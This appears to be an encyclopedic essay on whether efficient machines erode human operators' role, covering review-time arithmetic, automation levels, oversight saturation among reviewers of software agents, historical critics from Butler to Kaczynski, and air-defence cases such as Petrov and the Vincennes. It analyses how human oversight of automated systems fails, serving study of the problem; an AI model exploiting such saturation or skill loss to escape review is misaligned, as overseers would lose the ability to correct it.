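# Dependence on efficient machines and the role of human operators

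## The argument and what would count as evidence

An operator is a person who runs, supervises or can stop a technical system while it works. Examples include pilots, air defence crews, radiologists who read scans alongside a detection program, and programmers who approve changes proposed by a software agent. Since the nineteenth century, writers on machinery have argued that efficient machines gradually displace operators without anyone having to decide to remove them. In their view, each gain in speed or cost makes the remaining human work look like a delay, so that work is automated next.

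The argument is about dependence as much as replacement. An organisation that has built its budget and its pace around a machine cannot easily do without it, and a person who slows the machine down costs more than before. Laid out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. A machine does a task faster or more cheaply than people do.
2. Budgets or rivals reward those who use it.
3. Staffing, training and tempo adjust to the machine.
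4. Going back to manual work becomes costly.
5. The human step that remains is now the main delay, and so the next thing to remove.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) states the last step of the argument bluntly for software security. Where a program can patch a flaw in seconds, it argues, human approval is "not a safeguard but a bottleneck", and organisations will remove it for that reason. It cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held under a rule against human help. The competing programs found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 68 percent of those they found, at an average cost of about $152 a task. The article reports no new experiment, so its claim about what organisations will do is a prediction.

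The claim about tempo has older support. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) draws on observational studies of people at work to propose a "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use each improvement, as soon as it arrives, to reach a new intensity and pace. Woods quotes a review of the Gulf War which found that much of the equipment was meant to ease the operator's burden, but that commanders almost always used it to demand more. The law includes no rate or threshold. It also predicts busier operators, which fits step three well enough, but it gives no reason to expect fewer operators.

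*Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, forbids systems so reliant on automation, or on skills that automation has worn down, that people can no longer recover from an emergency or work by hand. The rule shows that engineers took this danger seriously, but it doesn't show how often it occurs.

The argument depends heavily on step two. A clinic with a fixed number of patients could buy a faster scan reader and give its radiologists an easier day. Unless something rewards speed, the clinic doesn't have to match its staffing or pace to the machine, and the later steps don't follow.

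### Four meanings of a smaller human role

A smaller human role can mean fewer people, less authority, less time for each decision, or less ability to do the work, and each of these needs its own evidence.

Suppose six operators in a control room approve the valve changes that a program proposes. The owner could halve the crew in a year when the number of changes also halves, leaving the remaining three with the same powers, time per change and skill. Or the owner could keep all six but let the program act at the end of the usual review period unless somebody objects, which reduces the operators' authority but not their number. The program could instead propose ten times as many changes to the same six people under the same rules, which cuts only their time for each. Or nothing visible could change for five years, but by the end none of the operators can run the plant by hand because none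 of them has done so in that time.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. Ghanem proposes that for reversible actions, an accountable person should set limits in advance, let the machine act within them, and have people audit a sample afterwards. People would no longer approve each action, but they would have more time for each one they examine. Ghanem hypothesizes that at high volume this catches more errors than approving everything. The article describes an experiment that could refute the hypothesis, but nobody has run it yet.

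### Authority: loops, levels and stages

Most writing on authority uses three phrases. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no person can intervene in time. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted armed robots this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches the phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, and a human-supervised one has a human on the loop. An autonomous weapon has a human out of the loop, which means that once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

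These phrases describe how a system is designed, which can differ from how it is used in practice. Human Rights Watch (2013) therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but supervised it so little that they were effectively out of the loop.

A finer scale came from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance, set out ten levels of automation. Later researchers adopted the condensed form below.

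| Level | What the computer does | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop |
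| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

The levels correspond only roughly to the loop categories. Even at level seven, an operator has time to interrupt an action that takes an hour. At level six, the operator's role depends on how long the veto period lasts. Ghanem suggests comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. An operator who has ten seconds to veto a decision that takes a minute to review is only nominally on the loop.

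A single number also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automated tasks into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, acting) and gave each stage its own level. Decision-support systems, such as the software that proposed targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran, typically score high on the first two stages and leave the formal decision to a person. That person may reject anything the software presents, but the software has already selected what to present, and a record of who approved what would not show that selection.

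### Review time

Review time is the working time available to people for each decision they must approve:

**review time = (people × minutes each person works) ÷ decisions**

In a hypothetical case, ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts have a total of 4,800 minutes a day. If a machine sends them 100 decisions a day, they can spend 48 minutes on each, but only 4.8 minutes if it sends 1,000. The rules are the same in both cases, and a person still signs every decision. The actual time per decision would be lower, since people take breaks and have other duties.

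Whether 4.8 minutes is too little depends on the work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on institutions such as patent offices and courts, gives the condition for having enough time as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time a proper review of one item takes, and C is the total time reviewers have. If a proper review in the invented case takes 20 minutes, ten reviewers can properly review 240 items a day. With 1,000 items a day, they have time for 24 percent of the load and must either leave 760 items unread or skim all 1,000.

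A more accurate machine helps less than one might expect if the number of decisions also grows. Suppose the machine errs in 2 percent of cases, a full review always finds the error, and errors in unread items are always missed. At 100 decisions a day, reviewers catch both errors. At 1,000, they can read only about a quarter of the decisions, so they catch about five of the 20 errors. Even if the machine's error rate falls to 1 percent, they still miss between seven and eight errors a day, compared with none at 100 decisions a day.

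Hiring helps, but only for a while if the load compounds. With a fixed staff, Naito shows, the time until load exceeds capacity is

**t = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g)**

where s is the ratio of capacity to load at the start and g the yearly growth of the load. The ten reviewers with 100 decisions a day begin with s = 2.4. At 30 percent growth they have 3.3 years. Doubling the staff adds 2.6 years, while halving the growth rate adds about three. If capacity compounds at least as fast as load, the limit never arrives.

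Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits it to fields where outsiders can submit as much as they like and no mechanical test can establish whether an item is correct. It does not apply to a hospital that controls its own caseload, or to software with a complete test for the property in question, if such a test exists.

There is evidence from a setting without AI that the time reviewers are given affects their decisions. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual US patent examiners through more than a million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Each relevant promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent, and the time falls by about half between grades GS-7 and GS-14. Over that range, after controlling for years of experience,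 the share of applications that examiners granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, even though they kept the power to refuse. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions, and a smaller share of the patents they granted also won protection in Europe and Japan.

The direction of the effect is probably due in part to patent law, which requires an examiner to grant a patent unless they can state grounds for refusal. Time pressure therefore favours approval. If reviewers instead had to justify each approval, the same pressure might well produce more refusals. A study of hurried reviewers is therefore hard to interpret if it doesn't say which decision is the default.

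### Ability and attention

Extra time helps operators oversee a machine only if they also have the information, the skill and the authority to change the outcome. Researchers have separate names for the ways skill and attention fail. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to overlook what it does not flag, despite other evidence. Complacency is checking a machine less when it has usually been right. Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it as a beginner, because a machine does the task. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that reliable machines make the problem worse because they leave operators with less practice for harder emergencies.

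Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system and what will happen next. It does not always fall when a machine takes over a decision. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which people and a computer shared a control task under different divisions of labour. People had higher situation awareness when the computer made the decisions, even though they had less authority. This is evidence against treating the four measures as one.

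Failures of attention may go unnoticed for a long time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy software agents, uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents outpace the people who review them. After repeated requests for approval, reviewers scrutinise each one less and eventually approve by reflex. This can happen long before any particular failure gets through, so a clean accident record is weak evidence that oversight works.

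For a more direct test, Ghanem recommends planting known faults and counting how many a reviewer finds unaided, then repeating the count over time. Another is to compare how often people overrule the machine with how often it is wrong, since someone who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it.

### What would count against the argument

A fair test of the argument requires choosing the measure in advance and comparing the same system before and after the machine was introduced. Otherwise, a defender can dismiss contrary results by switching measures. If staff numbers rise, they can point to review time instead, and if review time rises, they can point to skill.

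One kind of contrary evidence is operators moving to new tasks. Woods gives a reason to expect this, which is that adding a machine changes what the people around it do and often creates new work. Woods uses the term "Substitution Myth" for the idea that a machine can replace a person and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Such a move counts against displacement if the new work still lets people change the outcome. An operator who now writes the limits within which a machine acts has arguably gained influence, while one who now cleans its data still has a job but no longer makes the decision.

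Rising staff numbers count only against the claim about fewer people. If the hypothetical office doubles its reviewers to 20 while decisions rise from 100 to 1,000, the time available for each decision falls from 48 minutes to 9.6.

The strongest evidence against the argument would be cases where organisations restored human steps and then kept them. Steps four and five of the argument imply that restoring a human step is difficult and that the restored step will again look like a delay. A check that returns after an accident and disappears in the next busy season would fit the argument, but one that survives for years while budgets or competition still favour speed would count against it, more strongly the longer it lasts.

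Organisations also take people out of systems for reasons other than delay, such as because the work is dangerous or because the people made too many mistakes. These cases show a smaller human role, but they support the five steps only if delay was part of the reason.

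## 1863 to 2001: predictions that efficient machines would displace human decisions

The five steps of the argument emerged over time. The earliest version, from 1863, is about dependence and barely mentions delay. Delay became central only with electronic computers, and some of the best-known writers on the subject thought machines would displace human decisions for other reasons.

### Butler and the machines nobody can destroy

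In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. The letter applied Darwin's theory of natural selection, then four years old, to machinery. Butler argued that people keep the machines that serve them well, so human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He thought machines were already improving far faster than any living thing, and that people would end up in the position of horses and dogs, well treated but no longer in charge.

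Butler expected the growing dominance of machines to require more human work. He wrote that every day more people were tending machines and more were spending their lives developing them. A factory that hires more people to tend its machines would therefore fit his prediction.

Butler's letter ends by demanding that people destroy every machine at once. He adds that anyone who calls this impossible has admitted that human servitude to machines has already begun. This is step four of the argument, told partly as a joke, and the inference from dependence to servitude goes too far. A city cannot do without its reservoirs, but it is not governed by them. People who cannot do without a thing may still be able to repair it, replace it or put it to another use. Butler more or less grants this, since he says that machines need people to build, feed and mend them.

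Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) adds an explanation, missing from the letter, of why people must keep adopting better machines. The satirical novel describes a country that has banned most machinery, and its machine chapters present the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to do so. According to the treatise, machines cannot struggle for survival themselves, so people do it for them. Anyone who fails to adopt better machines and scrap worse ones falls behind competitors and may be ruined. Dependence grows so gradually that people never feel a sudden loss, and no open conflict breaks out. Eventually, by the treatise's estimate, they could survive only about six weeks without tools of any kind.

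After some haggling, the Erewhonians abolish every machine that has been in use for less than 271 years, and a civil war over the decision is said to have halved the population. Another Erewhonian writer objects that machines are only extra limbs, and that a man with a spade has a longer arm. This argument works well for a spade, which stops when the digger stops, but it is less convincing for a machine that keeps working unattended.

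### Wiener and corrections that come too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up Butler's warning almost a century later. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he noted that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, while the new ones also did some of the thinking.

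Wiener argued that people can lose control of a machine that works faster than they can respond. People control a machine by seeing what it does, judging the result and correcting it. If the machine finishes first, the correction is useless, even though the person still has every formal power over it. Wiener accepted that people could, in principle, come to understand any machine they built, but he worried that understanding it might take longer than the machine's task. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react.

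A working off-switch does not solve this, because the operator also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. An operator with full authority but no timely information is in much the same condition.

Wiener's evidence came from IBM checkers programs that reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them, and Wiener concluded that they had escaped that person's complete control. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the best-known of these programs, published a refutation in the same journal that year. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow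 from them by the programmer's rules. This is a fair objection to the claim that the programs had escaped control, but it does not address the problem of timing, because a program can follow its author's rules exactly and still finish before the author sees where they lead.

Another of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The number of wasted bottles equals the rate of production multiplied by the delay in stopping it. In a hypothetical plant making 10,000 bottles a day, a delay of 180 days leaves 1.8 million unwanted bottles. A plant ten times as fast would leave 18 million after the same delay, but only 1.8 million if its owner found out in 18 days. Faster reporting can therefore offset faster production, and a weekly stock count would probably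 have saved the business.

Reports don't help when a single action cannot be undone. Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day program the launch of nuclear weapons. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, so they would have to train on war games. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. For such cases, Wiener advised being quite sure of the purpose before starting the machine.

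Wiener also expected people to remain better than machines at some level of reasoning for a long time, though that level might keep moving upwards. This is close to the step-by-step retreat in the modern argument. But he explains only why a slow human step fails, not what would stop an owner who understood the problem from slowing down the production line.

### Ellul, Winner and the choice of a yardstick

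The French sociologist Jacques Ellul did offer a reason in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English ten years later. He used "technique" for all methods that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, including accounting, advertising and police work as well as machinery. He argued that once people can compare two methods by results, the comparison determines which one they use. In his view, a manager who seems to choose is only recording which method scored higher. "A machine could effect the same operation," he wrote, in a passage that Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, quotes in *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977).

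Ellul also expected operators to lose responsibility because he thought human intervention brings error and unpredictability into a technical process, so people fit into it well only when nothing depends on their judgement. By this reasoning, a machine slower than its operator would still displace that operator if it were more consistent.

In the passage Winner quotes, Ellul writes that a man gives up a method that was excellent from one point of view because it proves less efficient from another. Ellul leaves out that somebody must have picked the second point of view. A hospital choosing between two ways of reading scans may prefer one if it compares them by cost per scan and the other if it compares them by cancers missed, and it cannot decide which comparison to use by calculating efficiency.

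According to Winner, Ellul answered that people no longer examine such questions. They still talk about goals like happiness and justice, but they base practical decisions on whatever the available techniques can measure. Winner called the adjustment of goals to fit the available means "reverse adaptation". One of his examples is the American college entrance test. Computers scored it, so it could measure only what a candidate could mark in small squares in four hours. An official of the testing organisation said teachers were warning that schools would stop valuing writing if the test left it out.

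If control-room software records only the number of decisions per hour, managers may come to equate good supervision with a high count. A careful operator would then look slow by the only available measure, and replacing that operator would look like an improvement.

Winner extended the idea to large technical systems such as railways, power grids and defence industries. These have so many connected parts that they need long-range planning, which works better when fewer outsiders can upset it. Those outsiders include the people who set the system's goals. Winner described how such systems deal with outsiders by controlling markets, influencing regulators, finding a new mission when the old one runs out, stimulating demand, and publicising a crisis that only expansion can solve. He pointed to NASA looking for projects after the moon landings, and to power companies that advertised electric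 appliances while warning of an energy shortage.

One can explain each of these cases more simply as managers protecting their budgets. Winner would partly agree, since he insisted that people are present, thinking and deciding, at every stage. He did not say that reverse adaptation happens everywhere. He suggested measuring how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending fits his account and how much fits the ordinary one, but he left that work to others. His examples make the mechanism plausible but don't show how common it is.

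### Drift into dependence, and war too fast to direct

The dependence argument reached a large readership in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000). The essay reproduced a long passage that had troubled him. It came from the manifesto that Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, got newspapers to publish in 1995. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and injured 23 in the United States between 1978 and 1995. Joy condemned the bombings but thought the argument still needed an answer.

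Kaczynski supposes that computers can do everything better than people. In his account, people let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better, and so drift into dependence without anyone surrendering power or any machine seizing it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make well. By then, switching the machines off would amount to suicide, and people would have, in the words Joy quoted in Wired, "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions".

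Kaczynski gives too little support for his claim that people would have to accept all of the machines' decisions. A hospital that could not function for a day without its computers can still reject a particular recommendation from them. People who depend on a system are forced to accept every output only if they can no longer tell the bad ones from the good ones. His argument therefore depends on people losing that skill, which using better machines may or may not cause. Kaczynski also considered a future in which people keep control of the machines. He thought a small elite would then hold that control, so most people would still lose the power to make decisions.

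Kaczynski, who agreed with Ellul, had read him, and his brother said that Ellul's book "became Ted's Bible", according to the encyclopedia entry *The Technological Society* (Wikiwand). Wiener was responding to Butler, and Winner built on Ellul. These writers' views are similar partly because the later ones had read the earlier ones, so counting them as independent sources would overstate the evidence.

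Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer who had specialised in military intelligence, applied the argument to weapons. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) predicted that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. They would also produce so much data that people could hardly take a direct part in decisions. Adams did not welcome this but thought it was probably unavoidable. The US Army War College's journal published the article and reprinted it in 2011.

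A faster weapon shortens the time for a decision, while a larger number of weapons divides the attention of whoever directs them. Suppose five operators direct two aircraft each. If 500 small drones replace the ten aircraft, each operator has 100 drones and can spend 36 seconds an hour on each one, even if no drone flies faster than the aircraft did. The large volume of data also pushes commanders towards decision-support software, which selects the reports they see.

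These pressures rule out steering each weapon by hand, but people could still decide whether to launch the weapons, where they may go and when they must stop. Whether such limits amount to control depends on how much can change between launch and attack.

Other military writers doubted the forecast. In *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, Herr (2015) concluded from past operations and current technology that reports of human obsolescence were exaggerated, as they had been before. Earlier false alarms are a reason for caution about new predictions, but they don't prove a new prediction wrong when the machines have changed. People can also remain important in war, for instance as planners or mechanics, without having any control over individual weapons.

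### Machine tools and missiles

Most of these writers treated efficiency as a property of the machine, like its weight. Two historians examined how particular technologies had won out over alternatives, and found that people had chosen what the machines should be good at.

David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) is a history of automated machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. In the late 1940s American engineers had two ways to automate them. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer converted a drawing of the part into numbers on a tape, which the machine followed. Numerical control moved much of the planning from the machinist to an office.

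Noble gives two main reasons why numerical control prevailed over record-playback. The US Air Force, which wanted complicated aircraft parts, paid for development at MIT and later bought machines for its contractors, so early users did not have to show that the machines paid for themselves. Managers also hoped to take control of the pace and method of work away from machinists, many of them in unions. Record-playback never received comparable investment, and Noble argues that its disappearance is therefore weak evidence about its efficiency.

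Machinists stayed in the shops that bought the new machines. Tapes contained errors, tools wore down and pieces of metal varied, so someone skilled had to stand by and step in. At its works in Lynn, Massachusetts, General Electric experimented with giving operators more say over how they ran the machines. Noble attributes the end of the experiment to managers' reluctance to share authority rather than to poor results.

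Noble's case has limits. Some curved aircraft parts were very hard to cut by hand, and a machine cannot record a movement that no machinist can make. The Air Force's requirement was real, and nobody knows how well record-playback would have done with the same money. Later history supports Noble on one point. When computers became small enough to mount on the machine, machinists could write or edit programs there. Some firms let them and others kept programming in the office, so the equipment evidently allowed either arrangement.

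Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) examines the guidance of nuclear missiles. Each generation tended to land closer to its target than the last. MacKenzie found that this improvement depended on what institutions wanted to hit, and was not simply technology following its own course. US Air Force planners who wanted to destroy Soviet missile silos needed great accuracy. The Navy's early Polaris missiles, meant mainly for cities, needed much less, and the programme's managers resisted pressure to make accuracy the priority. Airlines bought related navigation equipment, and once it was accurate enough for crossing an ocean, they cared more about reliability and upkeep.

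Expectations also had an effect. Engineers and sponsors who believe that accuracy will keep improving fund research and worry that a rival is doing the same, so accuracy improves. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with a similar remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that the belief that technology drives history has real consequences when influential people share it. Adams's forecast could work in this way, since an army convinced that people will be too slow to direct its weapons has a reason to order weapons that need no human direction.

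MacKenzie's history offers operators little reassurance, however. Military services, laboratories and governments chose accuracy, each watching what the others did, and the crews in missile silos had no say in the decision.

### Whose costs count

If someone has to choose what counts as efficient, the result can turn on who pays for what. Suppose a firm could drop a human check and save S dollars a year in wages and delay. Without the check, errors cause L dollars of extra losses a year, and the firm pays a share q of them while customers or bystanders pay the rest. Counting only its own money, the firm gains by dropping the check if

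**S > q × L**

If S is $200,000 and L is $1 million, the check is worth five times what it costs, counting everyone's losses. But the firm still gains by dropping the check if it pays less than 20 percent of the losses. If the firm pays 10 percent, it saves $200,000 and pays $100,000. If it pays 30 percent, it loses $100,000 a year overall. The machine's speed and error rate are the same in both cases.

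This is a serious problem for Ellul's claim that the most efficient method wins without anyone choosing it. If "efficient" just means whatever wins, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. If it means the lowest total cost to everyone, the firm that pays 10 percent is a counterexample. Noble's managers also pose a problem for the claim, because they valued control over labour for its own sake. A manager who would pay to have fewer decisions made on the shop floor might drop the check even at a loss.

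A narrower version of the argument still holds. The people who choose a machine are likely to remove the human step if they bear the losses from delay and others bear most of the losses from errors. Competition makes this worse, since a firm that voluntarily counts everyone's losses has higher costs than rivals that do not. Arguments published since 2019 centre on competition. A court or regulator can make all the firms in a market bear more of the losses from errors at once. No comparable authority exists for two armies at war, so Adams's version is harder to answer in this way.

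Better accounting also no longer protects the operator once the machine is good enough. If improvements cut L from $1 million to $150,000, dropping the check saves money even for a firm that pays for every error. People might still want to keep the check for reasons such as fairness or legal responsibility, but it would no longer be the cheaper option.

Step four is the least affected by this, because a machine can become hard to give up whatever the reason for buying it. A workshop that chose numerical control to weaken a union still had to train programmers, and it could let its machinists retire. In the example above, suppose a court raises the firm's share of the losses from 10 to 30 percent after the firm has dropped the check. Restoring the check would now save the firm $100,000 a year. But if the reviewers have left and rebuilding the team costs $1 million, the firm would need ten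 years to recover the cost, and it may well decide to continue without the check.

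## 1940s to 2003: air defence systems faster than their crews

Wiener had encountered the problem of timing long before he wrote about checkers programs. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow studied how to aim anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes several seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner has to aim at where the bomber will be by then. Mike Ryder recounted in The Conversation in 2019 that the two men used the gap between an aircraft's predicted and actual path to correct the next prediction, which led them to the idea of the feedback loop.

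Other engineers were already giving the arithmetic to machines. Gun directors, which were mechanical or electrical computers, calculated where to aim while a crew kept the aircraft in view. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight did the same for a single gunner. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence by two international relations scholars, counts these gunners as still in control because they followed each aircraft by hand and decided when to shoot. Crews had previously estimated when a shell should burst and set its fuse before firing. The proximity fuse replaced this step by sensing the aircraft and setting off the shell nearby. Ryder thinks this sometimes took the human out of the loop completely, but that seems too strong, because a gunner still chose the target and fired.

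Keeping track of the whole sky was the next task to move to machines. In the Battle of Britain, radar was useful only because rooms full of people filtered the reports, plotted them on a map and passed them to the fighter squadrons. SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), which the US Air Force began operating in 1958, did much of this with large computers that received radar data over telephone lines. An operator selected a blip on a screen with a light gun and assigned an interceptor. The computer then worked out the interceptor's course and could send steering commands to its autopilot. People still approved each interception, and the network needed a large staff to run it.

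Anti-ship missiles further reduced the crew's role. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet missiles that flew low over the water. The US Navy responded to the threat at close range with Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, in service since 1980. An operator authorises each engagement in manual mode, but in automatic mode the gun fires at anything that meets its preset criteria, and the operator can only stop it.

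Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending a whole group of ships, covers the same range in smaller steps. Published accounts name its settings differently, but they range from people controlling each engagement to the ship firing on its own at tracks that fit rules the crew entered beforehand. In between, the computer prepares the shot and a person orders it. A captain can therefore move the crew between being in the loop and on the loop during a single watch.

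### The time budget

Suppose a ship's radar first sees a missile at 20 km. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 67 seconds. At 850 m/s it arrives in about 24. The time left for a person is

**time left = distance ÷ speed − (detection + identification + firing)**

The table uses invented but plausible times for the last three. Firing includes the flight of the interceptor.

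| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting to impact | 66.7 s | 23.5 s |
| Confirming the detection | −4 s | −4 s |
| Identifying the target | −6 s | −6 s |
| Firing and interceptor flight | −10 s | −10 s |
| Left for a person | 46.7 s | 3.5 s |

An officer facing the slower missile has time to look at a second display and ask a question. The faster one leaves 3.5 seconds, which might be enough to press a button but not to consider whether to press it. The ship also has to destroy the missile at some distance, which cuts the time to about one second if that distance is 2 km. If four of the slower missiles arrive together, the officer has less than 12 seconds for each.

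If radar detected the faster missile at 40 km, a person would have 27 seconds instead of 3.5. But because of the earth's curve, a radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at five metres until it is roughly 28 km away, which leaves about 13 seconds.

Faster machinery also gives the operator more time. If better computers and interceptors cut the machine's share from 20 seconds to 10, the person facing the faster missile has 13.5 seconds. So operators lose their role because of the attacker's speed and the choice of how to use any seconds saved, not because of the defence's speed alone. In the five-step argument, a machine makes its own operators look slow, whereas here the enemy sets the deadline, and a crew with no automation would face the same one.

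When there is almost no time to decide, waiting for human approval can mean losing the ship. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* uses ship self-defence to argue that having a human in the loop sometimes gives worse results than having none. Navies have responded by moving the human decision earlier. A British minister told Parliament in 2014 that even Phalanx requires a human to authorise weapons release. In automatic mode, this can only mean that somebody authorised the gun to fire at whatever met its settings. That is a real decision when a captain expects missiles on an empty sea, but a much weaker one when airliners or friendly aircraft may appear after automatic mode is switched on.

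### Petrov and the false warning of 1983

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. The officer who receives the first warning has only minutes to assess it, because leaders need most of the half hour to decide on a response.

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet centre that monitored satellites watching American missile fields. The system reported one launch and then four more. The Soviet Union was already on alert. Its forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and feared retaliation (Scharre, 2018, *Army of None*). Petrov told his superiors that the warning was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and that ground radar showed nothing. The probable cause of the false alarm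 was sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) describes Petrov as a "human in the loop", although he could neither launch a missile nor forbid a launch. His judgement about the warning was important because he decided what to tell the people who could. He drew on knowledge that the satellite data did not contain about what a real attack would probably look like. Such knowledge is a good reason to keep a person in such a post, provided the person is free to doubt the equipment.

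It is harder to say how much Petrov's presence changed. His superiors might have waited for the ground radar even if he had reported the warning as real. He said afterwards that he had been only about half sure, so another officer with the same information could easily have done the opposite. His case is well known because he was right, and an officer who dismissed a real attack on similar grounds would be evidence against relying on human judgement. Human judgement also failed that same month, when a pilot and his commanders on the ground, rather than an automatic weapon, made the decisions that destroyed the Korean airliner.

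More automation could help or harm an officer in Petrov's position. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that it could process warnings faster and give leaders more time in a crisis, but that it could also make the warnings harder to understand and lead people to give up their own judgement.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, five years after Petrov doubted a false warning, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had misread correct information from the ship's Aegis system.

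The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. A year earlier, the captain of the frigate USS Stark had watched an Iraqi jet approach and held fire, and the jet hit the Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy had since told its captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the event from the ship's data tapes. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, but he was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun. Once the aircraft was within about ten miles, he had less than a minute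 to decide.

Rogers received two mistaken reports. First, an operator picked up an identification signal of a kind used by Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The operator had to move the equipment's search range by hand to follow the airliner but had left it on the airfield, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. In the last minute, a petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the same reading on his own console but passed the report on without looking. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude as it changed.

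Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer's error was due to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way may reject data that does not fit. Bode and Watts point to another possible cause. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number had gone to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have seen an aircraft that really was descending. If that happened, "human error" is an incomplete description, because the system had made the error easy to make.

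The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought the last altitude report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. Crowe also defended the ship's equipment, writing that it had collected accurate data but that nobody had advertised it as able to tell one type of aircraft from another.

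The case shows that a person with full authority can be the weakest part of a system, and it is often used to argue against keeping people in the decision to fire. But removing the crew from that decision would not necessarily have saved the airliner, because an automatic setting would have followed whatever rules the crew had entered. A rule to fire only at descending aircraft would have spared Flight 655, while a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came close and ignored warnings would have destroyed it.

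The nearby frigate USS Sides had no Aegis of its own but received the same radar data. Its captain correctly judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane and did not fire. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Rogers, who was in the middle of a gun battle, but it suggests that workload and attention affected the outcome more than having a human decide.

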